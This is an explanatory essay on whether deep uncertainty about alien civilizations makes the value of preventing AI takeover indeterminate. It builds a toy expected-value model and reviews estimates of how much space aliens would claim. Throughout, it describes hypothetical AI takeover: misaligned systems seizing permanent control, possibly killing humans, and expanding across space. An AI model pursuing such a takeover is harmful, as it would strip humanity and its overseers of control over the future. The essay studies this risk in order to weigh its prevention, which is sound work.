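# Does Uncertainty About Alien Civilizations Make the Value of Preventing AI Takeover Indeterminate?

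## The question and the ideas it rests on

In an AI takeover, AI systems permanently take control of the future from humans, whether or not any humans survive. Suppose a person can make a takeover slightly less likely, for example by doing or funding safety research. She gives equal weight to everyone, wherever and whenever they live, so a being in another galaxy a billion years from now matters to her as much as her neighbour does. She wants to know whether acting would have better total consequences than not acting.

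The usual view is that preventing AI takeover would make the future much better. A few authors now argue that nobody can justifiably say so, largely because we know so little about aliens. If humans keep control of their future, they may settle a great many star systems. If they lose control to AI systems, those systems or alien civilizations may settle the same places instead. Whether that would be better or worse than human settlement depends on how common aliens are, what they value and what happens when civilizations meet.

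### Why the usual answer is yes

The argument that it does starts from the size of the future. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill (2021) argue that in today's most important decisions, the options that are near-best overall are also near-best for the far future. Part of their argument is an estimate of the number of future lives, which the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper sets out. Suppose humanity has a 0.1% chance of lasting until the Earth becomes uninhabitable in a billion years, with ten billion lives per century. There would be 10¹⁷ lives if humanity lasted that long, so the 0.1% chance gives an expected 10¹⁴ (a hundred trillion). Any real chance of spreading into space or creating digital minds raises the estimate. Greaves and MacAskill think that no reasonable estimate of the expected future population falls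 below 10²⁴.

Someone who lowers the probability of losing all this by one in a billion therefore saves 10¹⁵ lives in expectation, which no ordinary charity can match. But multiplying this way implicitly means counting 10²⁴ lives if humans keep their future and zero if they lose it.

The economics blogger Maxwell Tabarrok (2022) objected to this in *Parfit + Singer + Aliens = ?*. Most arguments for worrying about existential risk (the risk of human extinction, or of some equally permanent loss) assume "a morally empty universe" once we are gone. If intelligent life were common in the galaxy, another civilization would fill the space that humans left, and the loss would be only the difference between what humans would have made of it and what the replacement makes of it. Tabarrok concluded that humanity's future would then barely matter. That conclusion needs two further premises, that the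 aliens would get here and that they would do about as well as we would, and readers of his post disputed both the conclusion and the second premise. But he is right that these arguments assume, without saying so, that a future without humans has zero value. The assumption is easy to make when humans are compared only with other species on Earth, as in Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, which points out that only humans have any realistic prospect of settling space and infers that our extinction would be a far greater loss than that of another species.

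In the case of AI takeover, the usual answer need not depend on the universe being empty, because the AI may well settle space itself. The person in the example must then assume instead that the AI would make bad or worthless use of whatever it took.

### Expected value when the probabilities are ranges

Nobody can foresee all the consequences of an act, so people who want to compare acts by their consequences compare expected values. An act's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome. These probabilities are credences, or degrees of belief.

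Suppose a bet gains 2 if it wins and loses 1 if it fails. For someone with credence *p* in winning, the expected value is 2*p* − (1 − *p*), or 3*p* − 1. She breaks even at *p* = 1/3 and should take the bet if *p* is higher. But if her evidence is too thin to support one number, and the most she can defend is that *p* lies between 0.2 and 0.6, then the bet's expected value ranges from −0.4 to +0.8.

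Many philosophers would describe her state of mind with a credal set, the set of all probability distributions that her evidence doesn't rule out. No single distribution in the set counts as hers. An option has an indeterminate sign when its expected advantage over the alternative is positive under some distributions in the set and negative under others, as is the case for her bet.

Averaging the possible values of *p* requires weighting them, and someone who could not defend a single number for *p* may be no better able to defend a particular weighting. For example, if every value from 0.2 to 0.6 is equally likely, then *p* is in effect 0.4 and the bet is worth +0.2, but "equally likely" is a further credence that needs defending. Whether she should pick a weighting anyway is one of the main points in dispute.

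An indeterminate value is different from a value of zero, as a small change to the bet shows. If the bet pays an extra 0.1 whatever happens, a person who had valued it at exactly zero should now accept it. For a person whose probabilities range from 0.2 to 0.6, the expected values rise to between −0.3 and +0.9. Because that range still includes both negative and positive values, it remains indeterminate whether she should accept.

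"Indeterminate" also does not mean "negative". Someone who takes the other side of the bet loses 2 or gains 1, and her expected value ranges from −0.8 to +0.4, which also spans zero. Likewise, if the value of preventing AI takeover has an indeterminate sign, so does the value of letting it happen, and the argument gives no support to someone who would welcome a takeover.

Choosing between options on the basis of ranges requires a decision rule. Proponents of the argument mostly use maximality, by which one option beats another only if it has the higher expected value under every distribution in the set.

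### Simple cluelessness, complex cluelessness and unawareness

A person is clueless about two options when she has no justified view about which has the better total consequences. *Cluelessness* (Greaves 2016) distinguishes a harmless form of this condition from one that may not be harmless.

Her harmless case is a man who stops on his way home to help an old lady across the road. He delays other people by a few seconds, and they delay others. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds are enough to change which child is conceived. The consequences of his stopping then include everything that child goes on to do. These effects do not fade with time, and they are very unlikely to cancel out. In a random walk, which is a long series of independent steps forward or back, the typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps. So the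 remote effects almost certainly outweigh the help itself, for better or worse.

This makes no difference to expected value. His helping might lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but there is an equally plausible and otherwise identical story in which his walking on does so. If he gives equal credence to both stories, and does the same for every such pair, the remote effects add nothing to the difference in expected value. This is simple cluelessness, in which no reason favours either side. The reasoning needs some version of the principle of indifference, on which we should give equal credence to possibilities when our evidence does not favour any of them. Greaves concedes that the unrestricted principle leads to contradictions. (If a book's colour is unknown, the probability that it is red seems to be 1/2 when the options are red and not red, but 1/*n* when the options are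 *n* different colours.) She thinks that some restricted version must nevertheless be true, and that it plainly covers the old lady's case.

Complex cluelessness arises when there are reasons to think that the remote consequences of one act would tend to be substantially better than those of the other, there are reasons to think the reverse, and it is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other. Greaves's example is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that prevents the deaths of young children by distributing bednets. Each child saved adds one to the population for perhaps sixty years. Lower child mortality also changes how many children people have, and the survivors mostly go on to have children of their own. There are serious arguments that a larger population would be bad because the world is overpopulated, and serious arguments that it would be good because the world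 is underpopulated. These arguments differ in character, unlike the two stories about the dictator, which are copies of each other with the acts swapped. No plausible principle requires a credence of one half whenever the arguments on some question are inconclusive.

Questions about aliens look complex in this sense. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011, last revised in 2019), Brian Tomasik thinks it likely that humans are more empathetic than the average civilization, which is a reason to let humans settle space. He also thinks that humans would tend to run simulations of minds like their own, and that these are more likely to be sentient, and so able to suffer, than the simulations a random alien civilization would run. This is a reason against human settlement. The two considerations don't mirror each other, and it is hard to say how to put them on a common scale.

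Greaves was tentative about how much complex cluelessness matters. She allowed that a rational person may just have to settle on credences somehow, and then use expected value as usual. She also noted that ordinary decisions, such as whether to have children or give up caffeine, meet the same three conditions, yet most of us are not much troubled by them. Andreas Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, was less willing to accept the advice to settle on a number. He called it a "Naive Response", as Gregory Lewis (2023) recounts in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, because our uncertainty about a charity's remote effects is too deep for any single number to summarize. Mogensen concluded that we lack a compelling decision theory that takes a long-term view, does not understate our uncertainty and still supports the priorities of effective altruism, the movement that tries to do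 as much good as possible with given resources.

Greaves's cases take the list of possibilities more or less for granted. Unawareness is a defect in that list. Some entries are too coarse to evaluate. "A takeover AI settles the galaxy," for example, covers futures that may differ in nearly everything an impartial person cares about. Other possibilities are missing because nobody has thought of them. Someone who had never heard of the problem of aligning AI with human values might want to speed up the development of superintelligence to protect against other dangers, even if she made no mistake in weighing the possibilities she knew about. In terms of the bet, unawareness leaves the bettor unsure of the payoffs as well as the odds. Unawareness is one source of complex cluelessness, but a person can admit that her list is defective and still think she can tell which option is better on balance.

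### Where the question came from

Tomasik wrote about aliens well before anyone connected them with imprecise credences. He is concerned with reducing suffering, so his figures leave out happiness. He supposed that settlement by humans would cause 0.5 units of suffering and settlement by extraterrestrials 1 unit. Human settlement then causes less expected suffering if the chance that extraterrestrials would otherwise come is above one half. But a rogue AI might replace humans, or competition might erode their values, and Tomasik assumed that the result would be as bad as settlement by random aliens. If the chance of this is one half, the expected harm of settlement from Earth rises to 0.75, and the chance of extraterrestrials coming instead must exceed 75% for settlement from Earth to be better. He found it hard to be that confident, and he gave the result's sensitivity to such inputs as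 a main reason he was uncertain whether settlement from Earth would be better or worse.

Tomasik's argument is close to the later one, but he used single numbers where later authors use ranges, and he compared settlement from Earth with no settlement from Earth. Preventing an AI takeover instead changes who would do the settling. On Tomasik's figures, that choice looks easy so long as someone from Earth settles space either way, because cutting the chance that uncompassionate forces win from 50% to 40% lowers the expected harm from 0.75 to 0.70.

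Jim Buhler (2024) took the step to imprecision in November 2024, in the discussion under his post *The ‘Dog vs Cat’ cluelessness dilemma (and whether it makes sense)*. The post describes a billionaire choosing between dog shelters and cat shelters who wants the choice that is best all things considered, until the end of time. In the discussion, Buhler raised what he called the alien counterfactual, which is whether things would go better or worse if another civilization one day replaced ours, for example after human extinction, than if humans kept control of our corner of the universe. He named one consideration, a selection effect against concern for suffering among civilizations that expand, but thought there could be others pointing the opposite way, including some he might never think of. His credence was so imprecise that he could not compute the expected value of reducing existential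 risk unless he gave up on counting all consequences and left the alien counterfactual out. He distinguished this from having a credence of 50%.

The sweetened bet shows why the distinction matters. When the stakes on both sides are equal, any small extra consideration would decide the choice for someone with a credence of exactly 50%, but not for someone whose credence is severely imprecise.

In *Brief notes on key limitations in Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness*, written in August 2024 and posted a year later, Buhler (2025) complains that Mogensen, like many others who argue for cluelessness, leaves out the alien counterfactual and the important considerations that nobody has discovered yet. Buhler thinks that these are among the things we should be most clueless about, and that leaving them out makes it easier for sceptics to say that our credences need not be so imprecise.

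The researcher Anthony DiGiovanni joined the Buhler thread in December 2024 and argued that if an intervention's long-term expected value is positive under some credences in your range and negative under others, its total expected value gives you no reason to carry it out. His 2025 sequence of posts on unawareness extends this argument to every attempt to do good impartially. He used AI safety as his case study because it looked like one of the most robust causes, and he thinks settlement by aliens is one of several unknowns that undermine it.

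## How alien civilizations change the comparison between human control and AI takeover

Aliens can inherit the region of space around Earth only if nobody from Earth settles it first. Humans may stay in control and expand into that region, or a takeover AI may expand into it instead. It is also possible that nobody expands, either because humans have died out or because whoever is in charge, human or AI, prefers to stay home. People often merge these outcomes when they talk about "losing the future", but an AI that expands takes the region that aliens could have inherited if humans had simply died out.

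Whether any humans survive matters much less here. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, points out that even a takeover that left humans alive would probably lead to much worse use of the resources in space. A takeover AI could claim every galaxy it can reach while keeping everyone on Earth comfortable, whereas an engineered pandemic could kill everyone and leave those galaxies untouched.

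### A simple model

A toy model makes the comparison exact. It is only an illustration, since nobody has measured any of its inputs. Let the resources that a civilization from Earth would use if it expanded equal 1, and write:

- s_H and s_T for the probabilities that a human-controlled civilization, or a takeover AI, expands into space;
- v_H, v_T and v_A for the value that humans, a takeover AI and aliens produce per unit of resources, which can be negative;
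- f, the alien share, for the fraction of those resources that aliens would claim if nobody from Earth expanded;
- e_H and e_T for the net value that encounters with aliens add or destroy once humans, or a takeover AI, have expanded.

If humans keep control, they either expand, and produce v_H + e_H, or stay at home, in which case aliens take a share f and produce v_A with each unit of it. Human control is therefore worth

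s_H(v_H + e_H) + (1 − s_H) f v_A

and by the same reasoning a takeover is worth

s_T(v_T + e_T) + (1 − s_T) f v_A.

The difference between them is D, the advantage of preventing a takeover:

**D = s_H(v_H + e_H) − s_T(v_T + e_T) − (s_H − s_T) f v_A**

Someone who lowers the probability of a takeover by one in a million, and changes nothing else, gains a millionth of D, so her choice depends on the sign of D.

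The product f v_A, or the alien inheritance, is what aliens would make of the region if they had it to themselves. It affects D only through the gap between s_H and s_T. If humans and a takeover AI would both certainly expand, the gap is zero and D is (v_H + e_H) − (v_T + e_T). Even very common and very good aliens would then affect the value of preventing a takeover only through encounters. An AI that has expanded leaves no empty space for Tabarrok's replacement civilization to fill.

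If a takeover AI is less likely to expand than humans are, good aliens weaken the case for prevention, because a takeover would more often leave the region to them. With s_H = 0.9, s_T = 0.5, v_T = 0.1 and no encounter effects, D = 0.9 v_H − 0.05 − 0.4 f v_A. If v_H = 1, D turns negative only when the alien inheritance, f v_A, exceeds 2.125. Aliens would have to get over twice as much value as humans from each unit even if they claimed the whole region, and over four times as much if they claimed half of it. Someone less hopeful about humans might put v_H at 0.2. D then turns negative when the alien inheritance exceeds 0.325, so aliens who claimed the whole region would need to get only about 1.6 times as much value as humans from each unit.

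The threshold depends heavily on s_T. With the other inputs unchanged, D turns negative when f v_A exceeds these values:

| Chance that a takeover AI expands (s_T) | If v_H = 1 | If v_H = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 2.125 | 0.325 |
| 0.8 | 8.2 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | never | never |

Every threshold in the table is higher than v_H. This always holds when encounters add nothing, humans are more likely to expand than the AI, and humans would use the resources better than the AI would. Under these conditions, aliens can reverse the sign only if they would create more value with their share of the resources than humans would with all of them. So if human expansion would be good, aliens must use resources better than humans would to reverse the sign, however common they are.

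If a takeover AI is *more* likely to expand than humans, good aliens strengthen the case for prevention. If we swap the probabilities, so that s_H = 0.5 and s_T = 0.9, and keep v_H at 0.2, D is only 0.01 in an empty universe, because the AI's greater chance of expanding nearly makes up for its worse use of the resources it takes. With an alien inheritance of 0.5, D rises to 0.21, and nearly all of that comes from the greater chance that aliens inherit the resources if takeover is prevented.

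If aliens would do more harm than good, f v_A is negative and these effects reverse. For example, if humans are more likely than AI to expand, preventing a takeover has the added benefit of keeping harmful aliens out.

### Why takeover differs from extinction

If intelligent life from Earth dies out, the region is worth f v_A. Saving humanity from extinction is therefore worth s_H(v_H + e_H − f v_A), which shrinks towards zero as aliens get closer to claiming the whole region and using it as well as humans would. Similarly, the value of takeover relative to extinction is s_T(v_T + e_T − f v_A). So if a takeover AI has any chance of expanding, takeover is worse than extinction whenever aliens would have created more value in the region than the AI would.

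People on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, reached this conclusion without algebra. One post, *Alien colonization of Earth’s impact the the relative importance of reducing different existential risks*, describes a scenario with one advanced civilization for every hundred galaxies, where each civilization can reach its neighbours' galaxies as well as its own. A rogue AI from Earth would turn our hundred galaxies into something worthless and keep the neighbours out. A biotechnology or nanotechnology disaster would leave those galaxies free for a neighbour, who might use them for something we would value. The post concludes that people should put more effort into preventing rogue AI relative to those other risks.

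A commenter in the same thread quantified the difference, using an estimate that aliens would eventually reach about 70% of the space in question. Suppose that aliens are as good as humans, that the AI is no better than empty space, and that whoever reaches a place first can hold it. Human expansion then adds 30% of the space's potential value compared with extinction, because aliens would supply the other 70%, and 100% compared with AI expansion. Preventing AI takeover is therefore about three times as good as preventing extinction. The ratio falls if aliens are worse than humans or the AI has some positive value, and rises if the AI does harm.

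Maxime Riché (2025), in *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, developed the idea into a research programme based on two hypotheses: that expanding civilizations will claim most resources whether or not humanity produces one, and that ours would produce about as much value per unit of resources as the others. If both hold, whether anything from Earth expands hardly matters, but what kind of thing expands still matters a great deal. Riché therefore suggests that people who care about the long-term future should focus more on aligning whatever expands from Earth with good values and less on making sure that something does. Work that mainly stops early AI systems from ruining the prospects of both humans and AIs would lose some priority, because it makes expansion from Earth more likely but not better.

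A misaligned AI is, in a sense, another civilization, and one forum reader asked whether letting one loose was much the same as letting other civilizations take over. Riché replied that humanity and aliens are like random draws from the same pool of intelligent species that might go on to expand. Aliens too have some chance of giving their AI good values. A misaligned AI comes from outside that pool, because it is what a species gets after failing to do this, and he thinks letting one loose would be strongly negative.

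The reply is sound. But if aliens resemble humanity as it is now, before anyone knows whether it will keep control, some of them will lose control to their own AI systems. v_A includes those failures, whereas v_H is the value produced when humans keep control. Suppose that half of the expanding aliens kept control and produce value of 1 per unit, while the other half are runaway AIs that produce 0.1. Then v_A is 0.55, and the alien inheritance cannot exceed 0.55 however common aliens are. Since v_H is 1, D stays positive under the conditions given above. Assuming that aliens are like us therefore badly weakens the case for preventing extinction, but does not defeat the case for preventing takeover.

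Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, reaches a similar ranking in *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient* (2022). He expects a misaligned AI to do drastically worse than a random alien species, and gives nine-to-one odds that it would fill our region with things that have little or no conscious experience. He calls his figures rough and off the cuff. A writer in *Worse than an unaligned AGI* likewise would rather take the chance that decent aliens inherit the universe than leave it to an AI that would turn it into paperclips, even if that AI carried humanity's memories.

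In the model, raising v_T or lowering s_T can make a takeover less bad if it happens anyway. People could raise v_T by influencing what a misaligned AI would want. Forethought's *Project Ideas* proposes research on nudging misaligned systems towards better dispositions, in case people cannot align them well enough to stay in control. Riché's example of lowering s_T is to give early AI systems an active desire not to colonize space, which people could remove later if they managed to build systems that accept correction. Lowering s_T helps whenever f v_A exceeds v_T + e_T. With v_T = 0.1 and no encounter effects, an alien inheritance of just over 0.1 is enough, well below the 0.325 or 2.125 at which D changes sign. A fail-safe like Riché's would also make D smaller, because a takeover would be less of a loss.

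### Would a takeover AI expand?

The usual reason to expect expansion is that matter and energy are useful for almost any goal. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* sets out this reasoning before criticizing it: most goals give an AI an incentive to control everything, and the result would be about as bad as an empty universe. *Prediction: any uncontrollable AI will turn earth into a giant computer* considers an AI that wants to make as many worthless squiggles as possible. If it were clever enough to overcome human resistance, it would see that it could make far more squiggles by converting nearly all the matter it could reach than by converting only the Earth. It would also have to reckon with a rival superintelligence somewhere in space, which gives even an AI with purely local aims a reason to take territory as a defence.

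These arguments are weaker for an AI whose goal is narrow or quickly achieved. Energy from another star takes years to collect, so it wouldn't help a system whose goal is to get something done on Earth this week. Developers may also train systems to avoid large or lasting effects, and some of that training could still influence an AI that is otherwise misaligned.

An early AI might also be strong enough to destroy humanity but too weak to keep itself running afterwards, since killing everyone is easier than also operating the power stations and chip factories without them. Such an AI would not be in permanent control of anything. Under the definition used here, it would be a cause of extinction rather than a takeover AI, so it is no reason to lower s_T. A commenter drew the same distinction in the discussion of *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, wanting to separate doom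 by AI from intelligence never leaving Earth because AIs that make paperclips "probably would become grabby".

Commenters on the forum post about alien colonization disagreed about how confident anyone should be about what would follow an AI catastrophe. One guessed that notably fewer AIs would go on to conquer space than could end human civilization. Another accepted that a single misaligned superintelligence would be a serious obstacle to aliens, but said that in many other AI catastrophes it is hard to tell. This commenter would not go above 90% confidence on any feature of the world after such a catastrophe, because nobody yet has the technology that would cause it.

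A different argument for a low s_T comes from the absence of visible aliens. In The Conversation's *AI may be to blame for our failure to make contact with alien civilisations*, a scientist suggests that superintelligence may be a "great filter", a barrier that prevents most life from becoming space-faring. This would explain the silence only if the AIs don't expand either, since an expanding AI should be about as easy to see as an expanding species. But if AI usually stops civilizations from expanding, few aliens will be able to inherit anything, and f will be small. The case against prevention requires both a low s_T and a large alien inheritance, which are hard to combine unless aliens avoid takeovers much more often than we expect to, or their AIs are much more likely to expand into space than ours would be.

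The outcome of human control is also uncertain. In the *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, which Toby Tremlett hosted in 2025, MacAskill described a "Common-sense Eutopia", in which a very large and happy population has ended war, restored the Earth and learned all the science there is, but never leaves the solar system. This future seemed to him to capture more than a minute fraction of all possible value, so he used it to question whether value grows in proportion to a civilization's size. People might well choose such a future. But for someone who counts everyone equally wherever they live, one solar system among about 10²² reachable stars has negligible value by comparison, so this future belongs in the model with those where nobody expands.

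Staying at home would be hard to sustain, though, because a single group of settlers could end it. Soares expects that even humans of present-day intelligence would eventually settle a great many stars if people were always free to leave and try something new. He is much less hopeful that they could keep those stars without advanced AI. If humans somehow never built superintelligence, he gives four-to-one odds that aliens or an alien-built AI would eventually overpower them. Preventing a takeover by never building superintelligence might therefore be worth less than preventing it by making superintelligence safe.

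None of this settles the values of s_H or s_T, but a gap as wide as 0.9 versus 0.5 seems to overstate the case against prevention. A takeover AI has already shown that it can seize and hold power, and it wouldn't need billions of people to agree before it launched a probe. It may well be at least as likely as humans to expand. If so, the possibility that good aliens would inherit space is no reason to tolerate a takeover.

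### What the model leaves out

Aliens might take a very long time to arrive, and while they travel, stars burn out and the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach. If half of the usable resources were gone by the time aliens arrived, the inheritance would be worth half of f v_A, and the threshold would rise from 0.325 to 0.65. Delay therefore makes it harder for good aliens to count against prevention.

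Another intelligent species might also evolve on Earth. Riché quotes a comment in which MacAskill thought one could reasonably put the chance of a new technological species at 90% if *Homo sapiens* died out. Riché also quotes Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz, who note that the Earth has hundreds of millions of years left for this to happen. At the symposium, Mogensen doubted that it would, because he thinks evolution is unlikely to produce a second culture that accumulates technology as ours does. A successor species would make extinction less of a loss, much as aliens do. This possibility matters less for D, because an AI in permanent control would have little reason to let a rival develop.

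The model also gives the whole region to a single owner. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that different groups may divide future resources among themselves. Humans and AI systems might each hold part of the region, and the model could represent that only by averaging their values.

Finally, the model leaves out everything beyond the region that a civilization from Earth could reach. This may be a large omission under evidential decision theory, which treats a person's choice as evidence about what similar agents choose elsewhere. Riché thinks our choices could have astronomical value even if we go extinct, if they correlate with the choices of other civilizations and not just those of our exact copies. A commenter on the alien colonization post used the same idea to argue for preventing AI expansion even if alien values are unlike ours. The commenter reasoned that if we take care not to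 let our mistakes consume other civilizations' resources, that is evidence that distant civilizations are taking the same care, and some of the resources they spare will go to beings who share our values.

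## How much of the reachable universe aliens would claim

Nobody can measure f, the share of our potential resources that aliens would claim if nobody from Earth expanded, but several people have estimated it in much the same way. They start with a probability distribution over how often expanding civilizations arise and add a model of how such civilizations spread. They then give less weight to possibilities in which we would expect to see signs of aliens, since we see none. Finally, they choose a rule for weighting the possible worlds that remain. This choice is more philosophical than astronomical, and it affects the estimate more than any of the data do.

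### How often civilizations arise

The usual starting point is the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors to estimate N, the number of civilizations in our galaxy that we could detect. The factors range from how fast stars form to how long a civilization stays detectable. People have traditionally used a single best guess for each factor, and 64% of the published estimates of N are above 100. If N is that large, it is puzzling that we have found no other civilizations, which is known as the Fermi paradox.

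*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) attributes the paradox to using a single best guess for each uncertain factor. Suppose that the chance of a civilization arising at a given star is the product of nine factors, and that all we know about each factor is that it lies between 0 and 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, so the product is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then contain about 100 civilizations, and the chance that it contains none is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. But if we draw each factor uniformly at random from its range, the galaxy contains no civilizations 21% of the time, because a few low draws are enough to make the product tiny.

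The most uncertain factor is the chance that life starts on a suitable planet. Sandberg and colleagues think the rate is uncertain by at least 200 orders of magnitude. They gave it a distribution with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude, centred on one origin of life per planet, which they consider generous. The mean number of civilizations in the galaxy is then 27 million, but the median is 0.32. Before accounting for the fact that we see no sign of aliens, they find a 52% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. Setting every other factor to the most optimistic value in the literature lowers these figures only to 41% and 32%.

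Earth's history might narrow the range, but the evidence so far is mixed. According to Riché's literature review, Kipping used the early signs of life on Earth to argue that a fast origin of life is 10 to 15 times as likely as a slow one. The review also describes a study by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues of the timing of several transitions, including the origins of complex cells and of intelligence. They estimated about a 3% chance that Earth had at least a 1% probability of producing intelligent life. Both results could be right, since life might start easily but rarely lead to intelligence.

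### How they spread

Riché uses a very simple model to show how the number of civilizations affects how much they claim. All expanding civilizations set off at the same moment and travel at the speed of light. If there are on average *k* civilizations per reachable universe (the volume a civilization could ever get to from its starting point), the fraction of places that at least one civilization can reach is 1 − e^(−*k*). This fraction is 1% when *k* is 0.01, 63% when *k* is 1 and 95% when *k* is 3.

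The share f is somewhat lower than this fraction, because the places we would reach first tend to be far from any neighbour, but it rises just as abruptly, from almost nothing to almost everything as *k* increases a few hundredfold. Our uncertainty about *k* covers a far wider range, so in most possible worlds f is close to 0 or 1. Tristan Cook found the same pattern with a much more detailed model in *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (2022), where most combinations of inputs give a universe that is either nearly empty or full. An estimate of 0.6 therefore mostly reflects how much weight someone gives to the crowded worlds.

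Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) argue in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* that we live in a crowded universe. They model "grabby" civilizations, which expand fast, visibly change the space they control and stop others from arising there. Their argument relies on hard steps, evolutionary transitions that would each normally take far longer than a planet stays habitable. If life must get through *n* hard steps, its chance of completing them within a time *T* grows as *T*ⁿ.

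On the rare planets where life completes the hard steps in time, each step takes on average the same share of the habitable period, and the time left over at the end averages that share too. Earth's habitable period is about 5.4 billion years. About 1.1 billion of those remain, which suggests 3.9 hard steps. Life took about 0.4 billion years to appear, which suggests 12.5. After some corrections, Hanson and colleagues choose 6 as a cautious middle value and 3 to 12 as the plausible range.

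If evolving a civilization takes six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as Earth is a million times as likely to produce one. Small, dim stars can burn for trillions of years. If their planets are suitable for life, nearly all civilizations should arise long after ours, and we look strangely early. Hanson and colleagues explain our earliness by proposing that grabby civilizations will soon fill the universe, after which no one can arise in empty space as we did.

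Hanson and colleagues also infer that grabby civilizations expand very fast, because slow ones would take up large, visible patches of our sky, which we don't see. Light from fast ones arrives only shortly before they do, so few observers see them coming. The paper treats our own date as typical of when such civilizations begin, and estimates that they already control 40–50% of the universe's volume and that we could meet them in 200 million to 2 billion years. If this is right, neighbours would fill nearly everything we left, and f would be close to 1.

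### What the empty sky rules out

Seeing no aliens is evidence that civilizations are rare, but its strength depends on what we should have expected to see. Sandberg and colleagues updated their estimates using several versions of this evidence. The lack of signals from nearby stars hardly changes the estimates, since a galaxy could hold many civilizations too far away for us to detect. The lack of any settlement in our part of the galaxy changes them much more, because settlers have had ample time to cross the galaxy. Depending on the version, the chance that we are alone in the galaxy rises to between 53% and 99.6%, and the chance that we are alone in the observable universe rises to between 39% and 85%.

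Lukas Finnveden extended the calculation beyond our galaxy in *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* (2019). He assumed that probes travel at 80% of the speed of light and counted the planets from which they could have reached us by now. If expanding civilizations were common enough for some of those planets to have produced one, it should have reached us. None has, so high frequencies of such civilizations lose almost all their probability, while low frequencies lose almost none.

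The preprint *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machine civilizations might expand without the galaxy-scale energy use that surveys look for. If so, our failure to see expanding civilizations is weak evidence that there are none.

Quiet expansion would affect f less than it might seem. Finnveden's main calculation assumes only that nobody has reached our galaxy. Adding the assumption that we would see distant civilizations made no noticeable difference at 80% of light speed, because their light would reach us only slightly ahead of their probes. Quiet expansion would matter a great deal if the machines had already arrived unnoticed, since much of the region we could reach might then already be claimed. The preprint therefore gives more weight to searches for alien artefacts and faint traces of technology than to surveys for galaxy-scale energy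 use.

### Rules for weighting possible worlds

After these steps, someone who started with a very broad distribution will still think civilizations are probably rare. How she updates from there depends on how she treats her own existence as evidence.

Under the self-sampling assumption, she reasons as if she had been drawn at random from the observers who actually exist in some reference class, such as everyone in a civilization at about our stage. She therefore gives more credence to worlds where observers like her are typical. Under the self-indication assumption, she reasons as if she had been drawn from all the observers who might have existed. She then gives a world more credence in proportion to the number of observers like her in it, which strongly favours worlds with a lot of life.

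Decision theory can also favour crowded worlds. In a large enough universe, exact copies of a decision-maker on distant planets face the same choice with the same evidence. Under causal decision theory, she counts only what her own act causes, while under evidential decision theory she also counts the results of her copies' choices. A crowded world can then dominate her decision even if she thinks it improbable, because it contains so many copies of her making the same choice.

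A made-up example shows how large these effects can be. Suppose that, after taking into account that we see no aliens, she assigns 99% probability to a sparse world where f is 0 and 1% to a crowded world where f is 0.9. The crowded world contains 1,000 times as many copies of her, but each copy's civilization gets half as many resources because it has neighbours.

| What she multiplies each world's probability by | Weight of the crowded world | Average f |
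|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% | 0.009 |
| Her own civilization's resources | 0.5% | 0.005 |
| The number of her copies | 91% | 0.82 |
| The number of her copies and each one's resources | 83% | 0.75 |

The weighting should include resources because the model behind D sets our potential resources equal to 1, and preventing a takeover matters more in worlds where that unit represents more resources. The second row therefore fits a causal decision theorist who gives no extra credence to worlds with more observers, and the fourth fits an evidential one.

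But a causal decision theorist who accepts the self-indication assumption also ends up in the fourth row. She believes the crowded world is 91% likely, and halving its weight to account for resources lowers this to 83%. Finnveden points out that, for people who care about total value, believing in more copies generally leads to the same choices as counting more copies. A person can get a low f from these numbers only by rejecting both the self-indication assumption and the idea that her choice counts for her copies.

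The equivalence has exceptions. A commenter on Finnveden's post compared a theory in which only Earth has life, and is certain to have it, with one in which every planet has a 50% chance of life. The self-indication assumption favours the first theory by two to one, because our existence is twice as likely under it. Someone who counts the choices of everyone who reasons as she does would give far more weight to the second.

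Cook applied the competing rules to a full model with a middling prior. On the self-indication assumption, the chance that we are alone in the observable universe is below 0.1%. Someone who counts her copies' choices and cares about total value should act as if it were 0.2%. On the self-sampling assumption, the chance is 85% or 89%, depending on the reference class. With other priors, the self-sampling figures range from 64% to 95%, and the others stay at 0.2% or less. If we are alone, f is 0, so on the self-sampling assumption the average f is at most about 0.15 with the middling prior and at most about 0.36 with the most optimistic one.

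These results conflict with those of Hanson and colleagues, who implicitly use the self-sampling assumption and still find a crowded universe. Cook thinks they switch reference classes. They compare us with observers on planets that last about as long as Earth when they estimate the number of hard steps from Earth's timeline, but with observers on all planets when they say that we are early. If we use the larger class throughout, our early date is evidence that there are few hard steps or that long-lived planets rarely produce civilizations, and either would make that date much less surprising.

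The objection looks right to me in outline, though it doesn't remove the role of the long-lived planets.

If we assume that some planets stay habitable for at least 30 billion years, and use flat priors for the rest, the self-sampling chance that we are alone falls to 59%. It falls to 40% if the only evidence we use is that we don't live inside alien territory. So for people who use the self-sampling assumption, whether planets around small stars can support advanced life matters a great deal, and astronomers may be able to find out.

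Both assumptions have problems. Nobody has a principled way to choose the reference class for self-sampling. The standard objection to self-indication is that it lets a "presumptuous philosopher" be nearly certain of whichever cosmology contains the most observers, without doing an experiment. *Presumptuous Philosopher Proves Panspermia* applies that reasoning to the idea that life can spread naturally between stars. Universes where this is possible would contain a billion times as many civilizations, so we probably live in one, and our galaxy should have many living planets even if life hardly ever starts from scratch. Some readers will accept this conclusion, and others will see it as a reason to reject self-indication.

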